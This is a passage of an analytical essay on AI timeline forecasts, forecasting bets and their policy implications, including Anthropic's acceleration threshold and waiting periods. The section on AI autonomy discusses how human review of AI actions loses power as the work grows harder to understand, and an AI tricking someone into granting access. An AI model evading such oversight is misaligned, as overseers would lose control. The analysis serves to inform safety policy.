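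The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, and those were mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because they consider computing power less central than what AI can do with it. This made their scenario look less accurate, which is some evidence that they didn't choose the method to make their results look better.

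The uplift prediction shows why grading one's own forecasts is difficult even for honest graders. The AI Futures Project graded uplift as far behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of what uplift had been when it wrote the scenario. It explained that METR's study, in which AI slowed programmers down, hadn't come out by then. Second Thoughts took the resulting 17% figure to mean that uplift was 17% of the predicted level. One of the graders replied that the figure described the pace of progress, and admitted to being unsure how best to treat the revised starting point. A prediction can therefore get a bad grade because the forecasters misjudged the starting point, even if they were right about the pace of change.

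By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that overall progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November, they estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario, although a closely related measure, uplift, had been one of the scenario's weakest predictions only months earlier.

Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but the authors' medians were later than that by the time it came out. So if AI progress falls behind the scenario, that doesn't mean their forecasts were too early.

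### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, have argued for years about how suddenly AI will become powerful. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) considered whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and keep to its time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

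They staked reputation instead of money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because he had thought the result twice as likely as Christiano had. If it didn't, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit (log₂ of 92 ÷ 84). Someone who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky two thirds of their trust after a gold medal, or Christiano 52% after a failure. Commenters thought the shift toward Yudkowsky was too large, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question.

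Christiano later clarified on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market about the bet, that only the 2025 Olympiad could still decide it. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

He had also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of no more than a little over 2, so he regarded the bet as moderate evidence. He doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he made those changes when AI won. When he moved towards much shorter timelines in autumn 2026, he gave other reasons.

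The bet was also only loosely connected to their disagreement. Christiano described it as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with little bearing on deep facts about intelligence or on whether progress is continuous. Yudkowsky said they settled on it after he named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. They couldn't turn any of those events into a bet that would resolve in time. After the gold medal, one commenter admitted losing track of which theories had produced the disagreement.

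Luck also played a part, since the same models could have missed the medal with a different set of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. On a coach's difficulty scale, the five scored 25 or less and the sixth scored 50. A year earlier, a specialised Google system had solved a problem rated 40. The advance was in reliability, since the models wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap and had only one attempt at each.

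Christiano had also forecast a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the same Olympiads. Neither model solved that problem in 2025, but several AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026. A yes-or-no bet gives a forecaster the same score for missing a date by one year as by 30.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* announced a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024, Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

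Seven of the tasks are:

- following the plot of a new film
- doing the same for a new novel
- writing biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- mastering a new video game within minutes or hours
- writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

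The other three tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so AI must complete at least one of these three even if it completes all the others.

At these odds, Brundage should expect to lose money unless his chance of winning is above 91% (10 ÷ 11), so Marcus could expect to gain even if he thought Brundage would probably win. The announcement warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result affects only the choice of charity. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

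The bet is still open. An agreed panel of judges will decide what was technically feasible at a modest cost, which the two men suggest might be a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Recent mathematical results have improved Brundage's chances on the discovery task, although the judges would have to decide how much human involvement to allow. The prizes for writing may be a bigger obstacle for him.

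Both men agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so a win for Brundage would be hard for Marcus to dismiss. A win for Marcus would be much less informative about timelines. For example, AI could replace Anthropic's researchers in 2027 but still write mediocre screenplays, in which case Marcus would win even though the short-timeline view was right. Neither result would test the diffusion argument, because the judges consider what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

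### Which questions people ask and who marks the answers

People mostly write forecasting questions about things they can measure, and AI has improved fastest at tasks with checkable answers. A record of benchmark forecasts will therefore tend to show that forecasters were too cautious. An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament with prize money, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The AI Digest respondents also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

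Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions its author made in January about tasks AI might do by the end of the year. The author gave five tasks an 80% chance and five harder ones a 20% chance, which implies that AI should do about five of the ten. By mid-August it had clearly done two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem, and had arguably done two more. The author concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected, but acknowledged choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, a task that resembles one of Narayanan's tests.

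Two AI models did much of that scoring, and they disagreed about whether AI could already organise a child's birthday party. An independent judge with written criteria would be better, but some questions are hard for anyone to score. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, pointed out that one question asks what percentage of panellists will choose each scenario in 2030. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure, so the answers may not be probabilities, although the Institute reported them that way.

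### From one year to ten

There is little sign so far that accuracy over a year carries over to longer periods. If it did, the simplest way to settle the dispute would be to trust whoever has the best record. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Many of that tournament's questions were about energy or weapons, so it was a weak test of judgement about AI.

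A small error in a growth rate is also hard to see at first. Suppose one person thinks time horizons double every four months and another thinks every five. After a year, their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.5, which is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. After ten years, they differ by a factor of 64. Both might score well in the first year, but their scores wouldn't show whether the growth will continue.

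The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts, who gave it nine times the probability that superforecasters did, but a no would favour the superforecasters only slightly, since they gave it about 1.1 times the probability that experts did.

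## What timelines imply for regulation and for AI autonomy

Governments and AI companies have to make decisions before anyone knows which forecasts are right. Some safeguards would come too late if timelines are short, and some restrictions would impose heavy burdens for little benefit if they are not. A person's timeline therefore influences which policies they favour, though other beliefs can matter just as much.

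### From a forecast to a policy

Lifland and colleagues, who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, say it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced AI. Ideally, they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If AI is about to automate AI research, a government that waits for clear evidence may see it only after a company has built an AI nobody can control.

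Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, and their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends addressing catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty about AI as a goal in itself. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its harms would then be similar to the ones earlier technologies caused, such as inequality. For example, licensing rules that only three companies could meet might make those companies even more powerful without protecting anyone from superintelligence.

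A simple calculation shows how much depends on the forecast. Suppose an early restriction brings a benefit *b* if AI is about to automate AI research, and has a cost *c* if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that it is, the restriction is worthwhile when:

p × b > (1 − p) × c

Someone who puts *p* at 80% should support the restriction if *b* is more than a quarter of *c*, while someone at 10% should support it only if *b* is more than nine times *c*. If *b* is between those two values, they should disagree about the restriction because their forecasts differ. But if *b* is 20 times *c*, both should support the restriction, and if *b* is a tenth of *c*, neither should.

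No benchmark measures *b* or *c*. They depend on how dangerous the AI would be, whether the restriction would work, and how much people would lose by waiting for the benefits of AI.

### Beliefs that matter as much as the date

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successor. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. (He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.)

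Lifland and colleagues have similar timelines but don't think companies are on track to align a SAR, or make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. They also draw the opposite lesson from competition with China. They think that if an American company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself, so hurrying might not keep China from getting the technology.

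In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Mowshowitz suggests that a yes would mean Amodei's objection to a pause is mainly about China, while a no would mean it is about the benefits of AI or his confidence that companies can build it safely.

Trust in institutions also affects which regulations people support. Amodei would give regulators the power to block dangerous models, and he opposes a federal law that would stop American states from setting stricter rules. Someone with the same timeline who trusted governments less might consider a regulator with that power more dangerous than the companies.

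### What both camps would do now

The joint essay in Asterisk also looked for policies that would make sense on either view. Besides research on alignment, the two camps support these measures:

- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they think their systems are safe to use.
- Independent auditors should test advanced systems regularly during training and again at the end.
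- The law should give whistleblowers stronger protection, and independent researchers should be able to test AI without fear of reprisal.
- Governments should employ enough technical experts to evaluate AI models, follow how people use them and coordinate defences that AI companies can't provide alone.
- AI should spread through the economy, because people benefit from it, learn about its weaknesses and can use it to defend against cyberattacks.

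Both camps also want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research will speed up that much, but they agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic. The essay calls for companies to quickly tell the public about trends in their models' abilities, the rules they try to instil in the models, how they control them, and any safety incidents.

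These policies mostly produce information or help people prepare, which is useful on either timeline. None of them limits how fast a company may develop AI. The essay therefore doesn't settle what governments should do if the information is alarming.

METR's assessment of Anthropic partly tested the policy on secrecy, since the public got the conclusions but not most of the evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest of the evidence.

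### How much AI may do without approval

Both camps agree that nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions. Their reasons, which don't depend on a timeline, are that alignment is unsolved and that tests often miss misaligned behaviour. They therefore say people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.

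Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* team about whether human control of AI can last. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, and they think other safeguards can make up for imperfect alignment. The *AI 2027* team agrees about weaker systems but expects those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

Safeguards such as human review might fail as an AI's work becomes harder to understand. Suppose reviewers check a random tenth of an AI's actions and recognise every harmful one they see. If the AI does 22 harmful things, they have a 90% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9²²). If the work becomes so complicated that they recognise only one in ten of the harmful actions they check, the chance falls to 20% (1 − 0.99²²). Restricting what an AI can reach is more robust, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's work.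 For example, an AI with no connection to a power station can't switch it off, unless it can persuade or trick someone into connecting it.

The *AI 2027* team may be more willing than Narayanan and Kapoor to eventually give AI important responsibilities. The team says doing so might make sense once developers have rigorously shown that a system is aligned or adequately controlled, though they think that point is a long way off. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on deciding how to use AI even after it can do most intellectual work.

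Human review can weaken long before AI is superhuman. In the company data described earlier, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI wrote more of the code. According to Zinner, Anthropic warns investors in its stock-market filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" in its own research, which people might then struggle to understand or control. Anthropic plans to address this partly by having AI monitor the work, so people would have to trust one AI to check another.

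### Replacing a date with a threshold

In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to apply a stated safeguard if AI reaches a stated capability. Such commitments are an attempt to make policy without agreeing on when that will happen. Someone who expects the capability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can both support the promise, because it requires little until the capability arrives.

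Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), first published in September 2023, is a well-known example. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Some of its promises are much firmer than others. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, at the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic must filter dangerous requests, limit access and maintain strong security, whatever its competitors do. At the threshold for automated research, it promises only to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets that it calls "ambitious but achievable".

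If-then commitments still require a forecast of how fast AI will improve. If a safeguard takes a year to build, developers must start at least a year before AI becomes dangerous. If time horizons double every four months, they double three times in that year, so the threshold for starting work can be at most an eighth of the horizon at which AI becomes dangerous. If they double every seven months, the threshold can be just under a third of that horizon. People who disagree about the speed of progress will therefore also disagree about where to put the threshold.

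### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is called "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Zinner describes two ways to meet it. One is a model, similar to a SAR, that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that.

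The other way is for the company's AI to improve as much in one year as it would in two at a baseline pace. Several conditions apply:

- Anthropic must observe this doubling or expect it.
- It compares the new pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest progress it has sustained without such help.
- Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
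- Further progress on the same trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The result depends on the baseline. By METR's estimates, Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its historical pace, but only about 1.6 times the pace it would manage without AI. Using its fastest sustained progress as the baseline could also lower the ratio. On these figures Anthropic seems to have fallen short of the threshold, but METR's estimate is uncertain enough that Anthropic may have passed it by a wide margin.

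The statements about whether Anthropic has met the threshold are easier to reconcile once one separates what each was about.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Subject | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended filing | Progress at the company | May "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | Models as of 15 July | Plausibly met |
| 6 November | Cotra | Progress up to October | Met |
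| 9 November | Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 | That model | Not met, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amended filing | Overall pace and expected future models | Met |

METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and described the threshold as an early warning. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not met it by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considered a later period. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. She judged from METR's public conclusions alone that Anthropic had already met both main conditions, a doubled pace and a plausible link to AI.

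Anthropic's own declaration relied on expectations. A good reason to allow this is that by the time an acceleration shows up in a benchmark trend, the research that caused it is already over. Anthropic warned in its original filing on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

If-then commitments are meant to avoid relying on forecasts. But because the threshold allows expectations, whether Anthropic has met it now depends partly on a forecast that outsiders can't examine. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models, say how much acceleration it expects from them, or give a date. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them from the public report.

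The public learned of the declaration through a filing for investors. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies face legal penalties for false statements in such filings, so securities law may have given the public a stronger guarantee of honesty than the safety policy did.

### What the policy required

Anthropic's plans for this threshold include a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it would record all critical AI development and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by its staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. It must describe its progress in reports that outsiders review.

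Anthropic had already met one of the goals, which was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards). The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. This is progress against misuse, but it does little to help people keep control of AI research.

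These plans don't require Anthropic to slow down. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

The company did postpone training its next model, but the threshold doesn't seem to be the reason. Tech Trenches points out that two weeks before the company declared that it had met the threshold, its original October filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect its models from theft.

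Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

When Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, he also said that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes future models more capable. It can still use the model for alignment, security and other safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that the 14 days are much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require of every leading AI company.

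*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait would delay it by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year.

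The mathematician Olle Häggström wants companies to stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei proposes slowing to about 85. He considers a case with six more generations of models after self-improvement takes off, where waits of 14 days each would add up to at most 84 days.

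However, a short wait also has little downside if the long-timeline view is right. A company would lose two months of one model's help with research but could still sell the model to customers. The proposal is therefore easier to support than a pause under either forecast, although it would achieve much less than a pause if AI were about to automate research.

The rest of Amodei's proposal would turn much of the voluntary system into law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that leading companies would have to assess the risks when they began training a new model or using it internally, not only when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Regulators could also stop companies from training or deploying models that passed a capability threshold without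 matching improvements in safety. This if-then rule would have a stronger consequence than Anthropic's current policy, but Amodei doesn't suggest where to set the thresholds.

### Thresholds that change

Companies can rewrite an if-then commitment before it becomes burdensome. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

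Anthropic then clarified the acceleration threshold in version 3.1. The earlier wording referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which the company says could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. It chose the first meaning and said the change didn't significantly alter the policy. But Cotra estimates that AI must make researchers four to nine times as productive to double the overall pace of progress, so a threshold based on doubled productivity would be much easier to reach.

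There are good reasons to revise a policy. The original wording was ambiguous, and a company that could never change a threshold would have to keep using bad measurements. The policy also allowed Anthropic to take expectations into account, and Anthropic did so to declare the threshold met earlier than the observed data required, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to avoid the declaration. A sensible compromise would let companies change a threshold only after an outside body agreed, and keep the old one in force until then.

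### Companies that measure themselves

The regulated company usually has the best data, and it has an interest in the result. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private risk reports only because Anthropic allowed it, and METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions.

Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, as part of a system modelled on bank supervision. Mowshowitz supports this but says AI companies have not fully delivered on their promises of access, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company acting in bad faith could easily write a risk assessment that looked satisfactory, so regulators would need the power to reject it.

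The waiting period raises the same problem. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and when its security is good enough to resume training. Embedded evaluators could check the computing logs to see which model ran on which project. Classifying the work would be harder, because research that makes a model easier to control can also make it more capable.

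### The warning against trip wires

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues warn against letting indicators trigger policies automatically. Because measurements of acceleration are uncertain, an automatic pause at Anthropic's threshold of 2 could stop a company that was below it or miss one that was above it. If the measurements are about as uncertain as METR's, whose 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, a company whose true acceleration was 1.7 would have about a 15% chance of measuring more than 2, and a company at 2.3 would have about a 19% chance of measuring less than 2.

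But if officials decide what to do only after AI reaches a threshold, companies can use the uncertainty to argue for more delay. Regulators could reduce both problems by making only the less disruptive responses automatic. For example, a measurement above 1.5 could trigger an outside assessment within a month, while a pause would require a decision by people who had read the assessment. The regulator could also announce in advance that a temporary pause would begin if no one had made a decision by a certain date. This would protect against delay, although a false alarm could then lead to an expensive pause.

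### Which kind of self-improvement to restrict

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that many people confuse two kinds of recursive self-improvement. Weak recursion happens when a technology helps people produce more and better versions of it. For example, blacksmiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials to build more railways. Strong recursion would require a technology to plan and develop its successor on its own, which Ball says has never happened.

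Ball sees METR's results as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually do the specifying. He also points out that companies have greatly increased the computing power they use to run AI, so the acceleration may depend on how much they can spend.

Ball accepts that, within about a year, weak recursion could produce faster progress than anyone has yet seen, and that this could make AI more dangerous in fields such as biology and cryptography. He supports embedded evaluators, strong cybersecurity, audits and the disclosure of serious incidents. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, because the same progress could produce new medicines and materials, and because companies need capable AI for their safety research. He does want laws that keep people in practical control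 of AI development.

Narayanan has made a seemingly similar proposal to regulate closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI would presumably complete the whole cycle without people. Anthropic also says it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company is considering a policy change to preserve human control. People with very different timelines may therefore support a similar limit on autonomy in AI research.

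They would still disagree about when to intervene. Under the AI Futures Project's forecasts, weak recursion could turn into strong recursion within months, so a rule that applied only to strong recursion might come too late. Amodei's waiting period would also restrict weak recursion, because it would apply even when people directed the research. Ball wrote his essay before Amodei proposed the waiting period, and he was arguing against a ban, not a temporary restriction.

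Enforcing the distinction would be difficult because people could approve every experiment without understanding any of them, and the process would still formally count as weak recursion. An evaluator could test whether people were really in control by choosing recent experiments at random and asking whoever approved them to explain, without help from AI, why each was worth running.
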